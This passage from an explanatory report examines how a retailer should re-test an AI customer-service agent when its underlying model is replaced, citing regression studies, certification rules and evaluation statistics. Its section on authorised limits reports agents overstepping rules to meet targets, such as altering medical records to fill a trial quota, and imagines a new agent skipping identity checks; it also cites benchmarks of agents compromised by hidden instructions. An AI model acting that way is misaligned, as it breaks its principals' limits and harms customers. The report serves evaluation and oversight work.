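| Fixed schema | 84.6% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

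With free-form notes, the swap to Qwen made the agent slightly less accurate, although Qwen was the better model when it used its own notes. With the fixed schema, the operator got the full benefit of the new model. In the opposite direction, Llama scored 9.9 points higher with Qwen's notes than with its own. Goyal and Ray's planned test found that notes did not lose accuracy on average over both directions, because the gain and the loss cancelled out. But an operator only moves in one direction, so the average is of little use to it.

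The main cause was that the old model had left facts out of its notes. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes retained 85.6% of the facts needed to answer the questions, and Llama's only 64.5%. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style did not help, and no model could restore the missing facts from the notes alone. Such repairs never reached 90% of the accuracy the new model had with fresh notes. When the original transcripts were available, Qwen reached that level for 34 of the 48 histories, at a median cost of about $0.76, but Llama ran out of output space every time.

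Upgrading the search system can also damage the memory. Such systems use an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings are close together. Converting the whole memory with a newer embedding model raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but converting only half of it raised accuracy by just 5.0. The partial conversion caused no error message because the old and new lists had the same length.

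The fixed schema had an advantage in this experiment, since Goyal and Ray designed it for these histories and gave the models a different way of reading it. The experiment also used only two small models and scripted conversations, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect elsewhere. The retailer keeps notes on earlier conversations, and one of them may record that a customer's email account was stolen. If the old model left that out of its summary, the new agent will not have that information when someone writes from the stolen account to change the payout details. The retailer could still guard against this with little effort by storing such warnings in a fixed field and, where privacy rules permit, keeping the transcripts until it has tested the new agent.

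An agent also has to remember its own role and priorities. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) wrote 16 artificial identities, each with a name, an origin, a mission and a ranking of values, and installed them on three variants of GPT-5.6 called Luna, Terra and Sol. They ran 32 test conversations on each combination of identity and model, collecting 1,536 responses. The agents correctly named the identity they descended from in all 48 cases when asked directly, but in only one of 48 when asked to describe themselves freely.

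On the eight fully synthetic identities, the three variants differed more in acting on the identity's values (scores of 56.2% to 79.7%) than in recalling facts about it (71.4% to 77.7%). A quiz about the agent's role would therefore have missed most of the difference. Zhao and Zhao took only one response per condition, so they could not measure how much responses vary between repeated runs. They also set up each agent separately instead of moving a running agent from one model to another, which they leave for later work.

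The scores also depended on which model graded the answers. Claude Opus 5 scored the same responses 12.5 points lower on average than GPT-6 Astra did. If the retailer uses a model to grade its tests and upgrades it together with the agent, it may conclude that the agent got worse when only the grading became stricter.

### Failures behind an unchanged average

An average score can stay the same while the new model fails cases that the old one handled correctly. These cases are called negative flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong:

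$$\mathrm{NFR} = \Pr[c_{\text{new}} = 0 \mid c_{\text{old}} = 1]$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The change in the average depends only on the difference between gains and losses, so eight gains hide eight losses. The retailer's 100 payout-account scenarios might come out like this:

| | New agent passes | New agent fails | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old agent passed | 82 | 8 | 90 |
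| Old agent failed | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Both agents pass 90 scenarios, but the new one fails 8 of the 90 that the old one passed, a negative flip rate of 8.9%. If all eight involve callers who claim to act for an elderly relative, the retailer would have lost its protection against one kind of fraud even though the number of scenarios passed is unchanged.

Real updates show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of small open-weight models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

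| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct answers lost | Negative flip rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 277 of 951 | 29.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 234 of 826 | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 | 29.3% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 274 of 999 | 27.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 217 of 880 | 24.7% |

Gemma's accuracy rose by 14.2 points, yet the new version got wrong about a quarter of the questions the old one had answered correctly. Rates this high are probably not typical of an agent that already does its job well. The old models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, so many of their correct answers may have been near-guesses. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5 answered 1,196 questions correctly, about nine in ten, and Qwen3 got only 31 of those (2.6%) wrong.

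Ordinary variation between runs can also produce flips. If an unchanged agent had a 90% chance of passing each payout scenario and the retailer ran every scenario once on each of two days, it should expect about nine losses and nine gains. The eight losses in the table above could then be due to chance. If the old agent had instead passed the same 90 scenarios every time, all eight would be real changes. The retailer can tell these cases apart only from repeated runs of the old agent.

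Sheng and Lu tested whether lower confidence from the old model predicted which cases would flip. They scored the prediction on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores were between 0.74 and 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, but only between 0.44 and 0.64 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. For tasks like these, a deployer could not limit its tests to the cases where the old model had been less confident.

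Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model changed accuracy by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points in the three updates examined, since the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. If the old model is rented, this is possible only until its retirement date.

The prompt also affects how many judgements change when a model is replaced. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 disagreed with human judges in 6.7% of the cases where Llama 3 had agreed with them. A second prompt produced much higher losses for nearly all model families. Going back from 3.1 to 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements, so a deployer who reverses an upgrade after some months should expect complaints about tasks that had started to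 work after the upgrade.

### Successive versions of one model

Concern about model updates predates agents. Kang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which found that the behaviour of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially between versions. They also cite MUSCLE, a 2024 method for training new versions to produce fewer negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Recent work covers more versions and more kinds of failure.

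Some regressions affect the format of an agent's output rather than its judgement. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test of several Claude versions on programming tasks. Functions for database queries and logins stayed stable, but output changed more on tasks that required JSON, a text format that other programs can read. Sonnet 4.5 returned errors too early, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. A person could ignore the extra data, but a payment tool that expects a fixed format might reject the refund. One database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test on the first day and failed one the next day. The paper suggests that an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure was the cause, but ordinary variation between runs could explain a single failure equally well.

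Comparing models on too few cases can also suggest regressions that do not exist. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) scores models on emotional support. An early draft reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was markedly worse than Opus 4.6 at holding back advice, but the two models had only four scenarios in common. When the researchers tested both on the same 30 scenarios, Opus 4.7 did better. They also found that GPT-5 had declined sharply on this quality, which did not show in the overall score.

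The size and direction of the change also depend on which versions are compared. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) measures the gap between how often generated code works and how often it is secure. For models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap was narrower in the newest version than in the first but had widened in between, at least when the researchers drew 50 samples per task. A deployer who upgraded at that point would have got a less secure model, even though the family improved over the long run.

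Safety often improves with newer models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that newer Claude and GPT models committed fewer violations than older ones, though the trend was weaker or uneven for Gemini and Qwen. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, compares successive versions in the most detail. It pairs each task with a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, and records whether the agent's workflow was compromised in any of four runs.

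When Claude Opus 4.6 was replaced with 4.8, 227 of 719 combinations went from compromised to safe, and seven went from safe to compromised. From Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 310 and five, out of 812. The negative flip rate, which is the share of previously safe combinations that became compromised, was about 2.2% for Opus (seven of 316) and 4.4% for Qwen (five of 114). Some of these flips may be noise, since a combination that fails occasionally can pass four runs by luck. If the retailer's agent had Opus's negative flip rate on payout scenarios, it would fail two of the 90 it used to pass.

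### Staying within authorised limits

A model that resists compromise better than its predecessor may still overstep its instructions when it has a target to meet. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, built 40 scenarios in which an agent had to break one of its rules to reach a performance target, or could reach it more easily by doing so. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial had too few eligible patients to fill its daily quota, so it altered medical records. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario, telling the agent to achieve the result in one and only mentioning that the result was desirable in the other. Four models graded the agents' conduct, and none of them graded its own.

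Li and colleagues tested 12 current models and found that the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. They also tested the predecessors of nine of these models. Four of the nine newer models broke rules more often than their predecessors, and five did so less often.

Newer releases were therefore better at staying within their limits only slightly more than half the time. The count uses point estimates from about 80 runs per model, so some of the nine changes may be too small to distinguish from chance. Opus 4.7 had no violations, but even that result is compatible with violations in up to 8.8% of scenarios. The scenarios also put unusual pressure on the agent, and Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as incident rates in real use.

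When asked afterwards to assess their own conduct, the models often judged it unethical. Knowing the rule had not prevented violations, much as promises had not in the compliance experiment.

The retailer may well have created such pressure itself, for instance by telling the agent to settle 95% of requests without involving staff. The old agent may have missed that target because some callers could not prove who they were. A more capable successor with the same instructions and access to the payment system might meet the target by skipping the identity check, and its higher resolution rate would look like an improvement.

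## Which changes existing rules treat as requiring new approval

Some model swaps change almost nothing and others remove a protection, so a rule for re-attestation has to distinguish between them, preferably before the new model handles money. Regulators and certification bodies already face this problem with firewalls, encryption software and medical devices, whose makers also change them after approval. Each has its own definition of a material change, meaning one large enough under a stated rule to require new evidence or new approval. Few of these rules bind a retailer with a customer-service agent, but the retailer can borrow their tests. This section applies them to the swap from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5, with the agent's instructions, memory, tools and permissions unchanged.

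### Minor and major changes

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory evaluates the product, and a national authority issues a certificate that other member countries recognise. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), a rulebook from the board that develops the scheme, covers later changes to a certified product. A change is major if it affects the assurance (the grounds for confidence in the product) enough to "warrant independent re-application of the evaluator activities". A minor change affects the assurance so little that no independent evaluator needs to repeat any work.

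The maker first prepares an impact analysis, which records whether the change affects each piece of evidence behind the certificate. If the authority judges the change minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate's listing, which the scheme calls maintenance. If it judges the change major, an evaluator examines the product again, reusing earlier results for the unchanged parts, and the authority issues a new certificate. A maker that cannot show that the assurance is intact, or chooses not to, goes straight to re-evaluation.

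That wording comes from version 2.2 of the rulebook. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), the procedure of Sweden's certification body, relies on version 3.1 of February 2024. The Japanese translation of version 3.1, CCDB's *保証継続* (2024), has the same test for minor and major changes. Makers can now apply for maintenance until the original certificate expires, whereas version 2.2 generally allowed two years.

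Whether the Sonnet swap is minor or major depends on what the certificate covers. The rulebook lists a change to software outside the certified part as typically minor, provided the interface stays the same. If the certificate covered only the retailer's permission checks and payment gateway, the swap would probably be minor, because the model would be outside the certified part and both Sonnet models exchange text with the agent through the provider's API. If the certificate also covered the model, the retailer would have to show that its evidence still held. Most of that evidence consists of test results from the old model, and the retailer would have to rerun the tests to show that they hold for the new one, so the swap would be major.

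The size of the edit, a single line in the retailer's case, does not indicate whether the change is major or minor. CCDB warns that changing a very small part of a product can have far-reaching effects on assurance, while a widespread change may have none. It concludes that there is "no fixed method" for telling major changes from minor ones, and even a bug fix can be either.

Oddly, the test can require less re-evaluation of products that were evaluated less thoroughly in the first place. New source code can be a minor change in a product certified at the lowest level, because the evidence at that level does not include the source code. By the same logic, a retailer that had approved its agent after reading a policy document and watching a demonstration could change the model without affecting that evidence.

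Several minor changes can together amount to a major one, and makers measure every change against the certified product. This matters for agents because their models are replaced often. If the retailer accepts a fall of one percentage point in its payout pass rate at each swap, the agent could be four points worse after four swaps, despite passing each time. To notice this, the retailer has to compare each new agent's results with those saved from the original agent, whose model will have been retired long before.

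A certified product may also need new tests even if it has not changed. CCDB has a separate procedure, re-assessment, for checking an unchanged product against new methods of attack. An agent that stays on one dated model for a year could also need re-assessment, since attackers keep finding new instructions to hide in customers' messages and the approval tests contain only the old ones.

### Counting what has changed

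FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects keys. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) sorts changes into more categories than Common Criteria does, and one category has a numerical limit. The categories below are the closest to a change in an agent.

| Change to the module | What the testing laboratory does |
|---|---|
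| Nothing relevant to security | Verifies that claim and tests the requirements the change affects |
| Same module, new operating environment | Retests the algorithms there and runs the full regression suite |
| Less than 30% of security items | Tests the affected requirements and runs the regression suite |
| Repair of a published vulnerability | Confirms that the security changes only correct the vulnerability, in a quicker procedure |
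| Anything larger | Repeats the full validation, as for a new module |

The regression suite is a standard set of tests that checks whether what worked before still works. The 30% limit applies separately to algorithms, security services, self-tests, the module's security states, and security parameters such as keys. If a module has ten approved services and two change, 20% of its services have changed.

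An agent has no agreed list of items to count. The retailer could count components: a model, a set of instructions, a memory and three tools. The swap changes one of six, or 17%, and would qualify for the lighter procedure. The retailer could also count the action classes in which the model makes the decisions. The swap affects all four, so it would require a full validation. Counting action classes is closer to NIST's method, which is based on the functions a change affects, not the number of files edited. But a percentage is of little use for a component that takes part in everything the agent does.

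Under the manual, even an unchanged module needs the full regression suite when it moves to a new operating environment. The retailer's agent would therefore need the tests even if the model were considered something the agent runs on, like an operating system, rather than part of the agent.

The manual's rule for untested versions and environments would transfer well to AI agents. A certificate can list several versions of a module and several operating environments. Even after a change considered unrelated to security, the laboratory must remove any version or environment it has not retested, unless it can justify keeping it. Similarly, the retailer could retest record reading and refunds after the model swap, and suspend the agent's permission to change payout accounts until someone has tested that too.

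### Telling customers about a change

FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that companies previously had to give 30 days' notice of any significant change. Under the new rules, set out in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), they classify each change themselves, and only the largest kind needs advance notice. Companies could adopt the rules from July 4, 2026, and those already certified must follow them from January 1, 2027, with some grace periods.

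| Type of change | Example | Notice to agencies and other affected parties |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary security patches | None |
| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service | Within 10 business days after the change |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that uses federal data in a new way | 30 and again 10 business days before the change, then after completion and after verification |

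A change to the certification class of the whole service falls outside this table and requires a new assessment. For any other change, the company asks first whether it is routine, then whether it is transformative. A change that is neither is adaptive.

Suppose federal agencies used the retailer's agent through a certified service. The Sonnet swap would then be an adaptive change. FedRAMP's own example of adding a model supports this, provided no federal data reaches a new service. The swap would not be routine, because a routine repair installs a better version of the same component "running in the exact same way", and nobody can promise that for a new model. Nor would it be transformative, since customer data would go to the same provider as before. Switching to another company's model could well be transformative, because the data would then go to a new third party.

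FedRAMP's classification of a change depends much more on where data goes than on how the agent behaves. Based on its examples, a company would have no reason to treat the third swap differently from the two that Kang and colleagues counted as drift.

An adaptive change requires the company to verify existing functions, but only after making the change. At the retailer's volume, about 770 payout-account changes could go through in the two weeks before anyone outside had to be told about the new model. This timing is reasonable for a new version of a database, whose faults usually show up as errors, but a misdirected payout may look like a success in every log.

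Anthropic's 61 days' notice of Sonnet 4.5's retirement comes to about 40 US business days. If a company had to replace the model with one from another provider and treated this as a transformative change, it would have to announce its plans 30 business days before starting, leaving about two weeks to choose a replacement. FedRAMP allows companies to skip advance notice in an emergency and supply the paperwork and assessment afterwards, but a retirement announced two months ahead is unlikely to count as an emergency.

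### Approving changes in advance

A company that knows its model will retire can ask for approval of the replacement procedure before the replacement exists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers this to makers of medical devices that use AI. Congress created the option in 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the plan has three parts:

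- A description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
- A modification protocol lays down how the maker will develop, test and release each change, including the results it must achieve.
- An impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

Once the FDA has authorised a medical device's predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in it without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan's protocol and the device keeps its intended use. A change outside the plan needs a new submission if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

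The retailer could write such a plan for its customer-service agent, although the agent is not a medical device. The retailer would list one modification, replacing the model with a later Sonnet model from the same provider, with no change to tools or permissions. The protocol would specify the test scenarios, the number of runs, the pass mark for each action class and the person who can stop the release. The impact assessment might include the risk that a more capable model skips the identity check, and the scenarios that test for it. The retailer could release Sonnet 5.5 under the existing approval if it passed, but would need a new decision if it failed on payout accounts, because the plan would not cover that release.

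The retailer still has to run all the tests, but the plan settles in advance which tests to run and what counts as passing. Without it, the retailer would have to argue about this in November, with the retirement date approaching and a strong wish to find the new model acceptable. The FDA wrote its guidance mainly for makers that retrain their own models, so a protocol normally also describes the training data and retraining method. A company that rents its model could not provide those details and would have to rely more on its tests of the finished agent.

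The EU's AI Act gives less leeway for planned changes. It requires a conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before it goes into use. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider had assessed it.

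An agent that answers questions and issues refunds is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but it would be if the retailer also let it assess customers' creditworthiness to decide who may pay in instalments. In that case the retailer would first check whether its original assessment had provided for the Sonnet swap. If not, it would check whether the new model affects compliance with, for example, the requirements on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The word "adversely" does not appear in the definition, so even an improvement might count. The retailer would have to test the agent to find out whether compliance is affected, and that testing is most of the work of the new assessment. For credit scoring, the provider carries out this assessment itself, without an outside body.

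For systems that continue to learn after they go into use, Article 43(4) also exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. An agent whose rented model is replaced does not fit that description well. The retailer would have a better argument under the definition of substantial modification, which excludes changes planned in the first assessment. It is uncertain how specific the plan has to be. In March the retailer could have described a procedure for replacing the model, but it could not have assessed Sonnet 5.5 if that model did not yet exist.

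Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats a substantially modified system as a new AI system, which is the closest any of these rules comes to giving the agent a new identity. If a company bought a high-risk agent and its change of model counted as a substantial modification, Article 25 would also transfer the supplier's duties as provider to that company, including documentation and risk management. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

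### What the developer's assessment covers

By the time Sonnet 5.5 reaches the retailer, its developer has assessed it. The rules for such assessments concern severe risks from the model itself. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to examine risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control before release. It also asks them to update their report when they have reason to believe that their case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined", for instance because further training or new tools have changed its capabilities.

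The code requires less of a developer when a new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. This makes sense for biological weapons, where a less capable model gives less help. It can mislead a deployer, because a less capable model may also be easier to fool. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, resistance to hidden instructions depended mostly on the model. A developer could therefore correctly classify a new model as similarly safe even if the retailer's agent lost most of its resistance to fraud after switching to it.

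Developers' own policies set similar triggers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models and agentic systems that substantially extend what AI can do. It also covers smaller updates that show unexpected signs of a large gain in capability, and changes in deployment that mean an earlier report no longer reasonably applies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of further development. Version 3.0, in effect since February 2026, requires regular risk reports instead, so the passage of time can prompt a new assessment, as can a new model.

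OpenAI's clause on deployment comes closest to the retailer's problem, but it covers changes that OpenAI makes, such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model. Neither company commits to checking whether a particular retailer's agent asks for proof of identity before it changes a bank account, and neither could, because they don't have the retailer's instructions or tools.

The developer and the retailer may also need to redo their assessments at different times. A developer that adjusts a model slightly may have no reason to reopen its assessment, even if the adjustment breaks the retailer's refund tool. Or it may publish a long new report on a model's skill at cyberattacks while the retailer's agent behaves exactly as before. The retailer should read the report for warnings, but it cannot treat a developer's finished assessment as evidence about its own agent, or the lack of a new one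 as evidence that nothing relevant has changed.

### When nobody can analyse the impact

Most of these rules share a design, even though they cover different subjects. They have a list or definition that identifies serious changes, a test of impact, and a lighter procedure for other changes. Rules for agents have begun to follow this design. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, calls for companies to document which changes need formal approval, and gives the choice of model as one example. A deployer that adopts such a list at least ensures that someone notices a change of model and signs off on it.

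The test of impact is harder to apply to a model swap. When a maker changes a firewall, it can compare the old source code with the new, see that the login component is identical and skip rerunning the login tests. After a model swap, all the weights may differ, and nobody could tell from them how the agent will treat a caller who claims to be acting for a relative. In an honest impact analysis, every test that depends on the model's judgement would therefore count as affected.

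The retailer could run a small set of tests, rather than rely on analysis, to decide whether it needs the large set. This works for big differences but not for rare failures. If the new agent mishandled 2% of payout requests, which would mean 400 wrong payout accounts a year, 50 independent runs would still show no failures about 36% of the time. A screening test large enough to rule out that error rate would start to approach the size of the full evaluation.

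So the outcome of a model swap depends largely on what the rule requires when the swap's impact is unknown. Common Criteria requires an independent re-evaluation unless the maker can show that the product's assurance is intact. FedRAMP treats a significant change as adaptive unless it fits another category, which lets the company proceed and give notice afterward. FedRAMP's default suits a service that changes constantly and whose faults can be reversed, but it suits payout accounts badly because the money may be gone before anyone has verified the change.

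Impact analysis is still possible for the parts of the agent that the model cannot influence. For example, the retailer's payment system might refuse any change of payout account until the account's owner confirms it on a registered phone. If that check runs in ordinary software outside the model, the retailer can show that the swap did not change it, and earlier tests of the check remain valid. The retailer would still have to test whether the new agent sends the right account number for confirmation, and what the agent tells a caller who no longer has the phone.

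## Re-running the full evaluation

A model swap can change the result of any test that depends on the model's judgement, so a full re-evaluation repeats all of them. One pass through the retailer's approval suite on Sonnet 5.5 takes 6,000 runs and costs $2,400 in model fees. The retailer also needs to run the old agent through the suite for comparison before Sonnet 4.5 is retired.

### Changing only the model

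The retailer changes only the model and freezes everything else, including the system prompt, memory, tools, simulated customers and grading code. It then runs both agents on the same scenarios. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a comparison counts as paired only if both systems receive the same task state and go through the same execution and scoring code. If a refund from an earlier run is still in the test database when the new agent starts, that agent gets a different task, even though the scenario has the same name.

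Grading code can mislead evaluators as badly as the agent can. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. In its airline customer-service tests, a general-purpose agent trailed an agent built for the benchmark by 13 points on tasks that involve the database. The grader ran only after a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose agent often closed conversations in a way that did not count as an ending. As a result, the grader scored only 51% of that agent's conversations, and the system recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the unscored conversations under the benchmark's own rule, the two agents tied across nine models.

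A new model whose goodbyes differ from the old model's could trigger the same fault in the retailer's suite. Before looking at the pass rate, the retailer should therefore check what share of runs the grader scored.

Old results can be compared with new ones only if the same version of the grader produced both. Liu also re-graded saved conversations from τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, with newer versions of its grading code. One correct and announced fix moved a model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In the telecom tests, a faulty check lowered four sets of scores by 59 to 82 points without stopping the program or marking the scores as wrong. If the retailer has updated its grader since March, it has to re-grade the March conversations with the current version and investigate every verdict that changes.

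### Telling a change from noise

Kang and colleagues measured replication variance with one extra session of each agent. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used far more repetition, running each of 900 test items 50 times on each of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and changing only the model's name in the request. They counted an item as reliably changed if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. As a check, they shuffled the model labels 1,000 times and never found a reliable change in the shuffled data.

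| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

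Each upgrade made performance reliably worse on some items, even where the average rose. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still made mistakes, so the shares of items that got worse are probably higher than a deployer would find in an easy workload.

The scoring rule also affects the result. The 3.9-point fall in the instruction-following score shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring tolerated small differences in format. The retailer should use the strict score for calls to the payment tool and the tolerant score for messages to customers.

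A single run of each model does not reliably show which individual items got worse after an upgrade. Across all the upgrades that Xu and Wu compared, 202 results were reliably worse. A single randomly chosen run of each model showed a switch from right to wrong in only 87 of these, and also showed 88 such switches on items that had not reliably declined.

Five runs per scenario help the retailer estimate the average for an action class but are too few to judge one scenario. Suppose the old agent passes a payout scenario in all five runs and the new one fails it in all five. If nothing has changed, a split this extreme has a 0.8% chance of occurring under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. But the retailer is checking 100 payout scenarios at once, so under Xu and Wu's correction, at least 16 would have to flip this completely before any counted as a reliable change.

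A cheaper option is to run the ten most suspicious scenarios another 50 times on each model, which would cost $400. The retailer should judge these scenarios on the new runs alone, since it picked them for their bad results in the old ones.

### Adjusting the prompt

The comparison may show that the old prompt no longer suits the new model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema et al., 2025) describes this at Tursio, whose search application turns questions into database queries. Tursio's prompts passed every regression test on GPT-4-32k but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed explicit instructions more closely and inferred less. For example, it failed to sort the results by date when a user asked for a trend "over time". With rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 passed all the tests.

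Rewriting the prompt is a second change to the agent. The retailer's first comparison covers the new model with the old prompt, but the retailer will deploy the new model with the new prompt. An instruction that stops Sonnet 5.5 from asking needless questions about refunds might also stop it from asking who wants to change a payout account. The retailer therefore has to run the whole suite again after the last edit. It should also keep the results from the old prompt, because it can use them to tell whether a new failure came from the model or from the rewriting.

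Tursio's team tested, rewrote the failing prompts and tested again until everything passed, so the 100% score does not estimate how often the application will succeed on questions the team has not tried. To estimate that, a deployer needs held-out cases, which are scenarios that nobody looks at while adjusting the prompt.

Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, show why these matter. Their company, Verint, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million conversations a month. An automatic optimiser produced two new prompts for one candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. These raised the rate of correct answers by 8.0 and 6.6 points on a company test set. On HotpotQA, a public question set, the same prompts lowered it by 0.5 and 2.2 points, both within the margin of error. The optimiser had practised on part of HotpotQA,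 so this is not the usual case of a prompt that works only on its training questions. Casey and colleagues could not conclude that either prompt was a general improvement, though a team with only the company's test set would probably have adopted one.

If the new agent fails a held-out case and the retailer edits the prompt in response, that case has become part of the tuning, and the retailer needs a fresh one for the next final test.

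### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the new agent passes all 500 payout runs. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 500 runs the bound is 0.6%. With 20,000 payout-account changes a year, 500 test runs without a failure are still compatible with up to 120 failures a year.

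Even this is too optimistic, because five runs of one scenario are not independent. The caller tells the same story each time, and an agent that sees through it once will probably do so again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty of an average score into two parts. With $n$ scenarios and $K$ runs of each, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

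where $x$ is the agent's pass probability on a randomly chosen scenario and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs of the same scenario. Extra runs reduce only the second term. In Miller's worked example, with scenarios spread evenly from impossible to trivial, going from one run to two cuts the variance by a third. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

The usual correction divides the number of runs by a design effect $D$, as *AdMem* (2026) explains for agents whose tasks share a memory. For groups of five runs with correlation $r$, $D = 1 + 4r$. The bound for the retailer's clean payout result then depends on $r$:

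| Correlation between runs of one scenario | Effective number of runs | Upper bound | Failures a year at the bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (independent) | 500 | 0.6% | 120 |
| 0.5 | 167 | 1.8% | 360 |
| 1 (identical) | 100 | 3.0% | 600 |

The retailer can't estimate the correlation from a result with no failures, so it should quote the last row. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of memory in software agents, likewise counts 180 runs of 60 tasks conservatively, as 60 independent cases. If 20 of the retailer's scenarios are variations on the caller with an elderly relative, even 100 overstates the number of independent cases. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on a reading test in which many questions share a passage.

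To lower the bound to one failure in a thousand, or 20 a year, the retailer would need clean results on 3,000 different payout scenarios. Running each once would cost only $1,200, but someone would have to write them. Splitting the existing 100 into a tuning half and a held-out half would raise the bound to 6%, even if all 50 held-out scenarios were clean.

Comparing two agents that both fail sometimes requires a different calculation. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of scenarios needed to detect a difference between pass rates $p_A$ and $p_B$:

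$$N = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta}}{p_A - p_B}\right)^2 \left(v_A + v_B - 2\rho\sqrt{v_A v_B}\right)$$

Here $v_A = p_A(1-p_A)$ is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result for the first agent, and $v_B$ is the same for the second. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power), $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.84. The correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly the two agents tend to pass and fail the same scenarios. To detect a fall from 97% to 94% with $\rho = 0$, the retailer needs $7.85 \times 0.0855 / 0.0009$, or about 745 independent runs per model.

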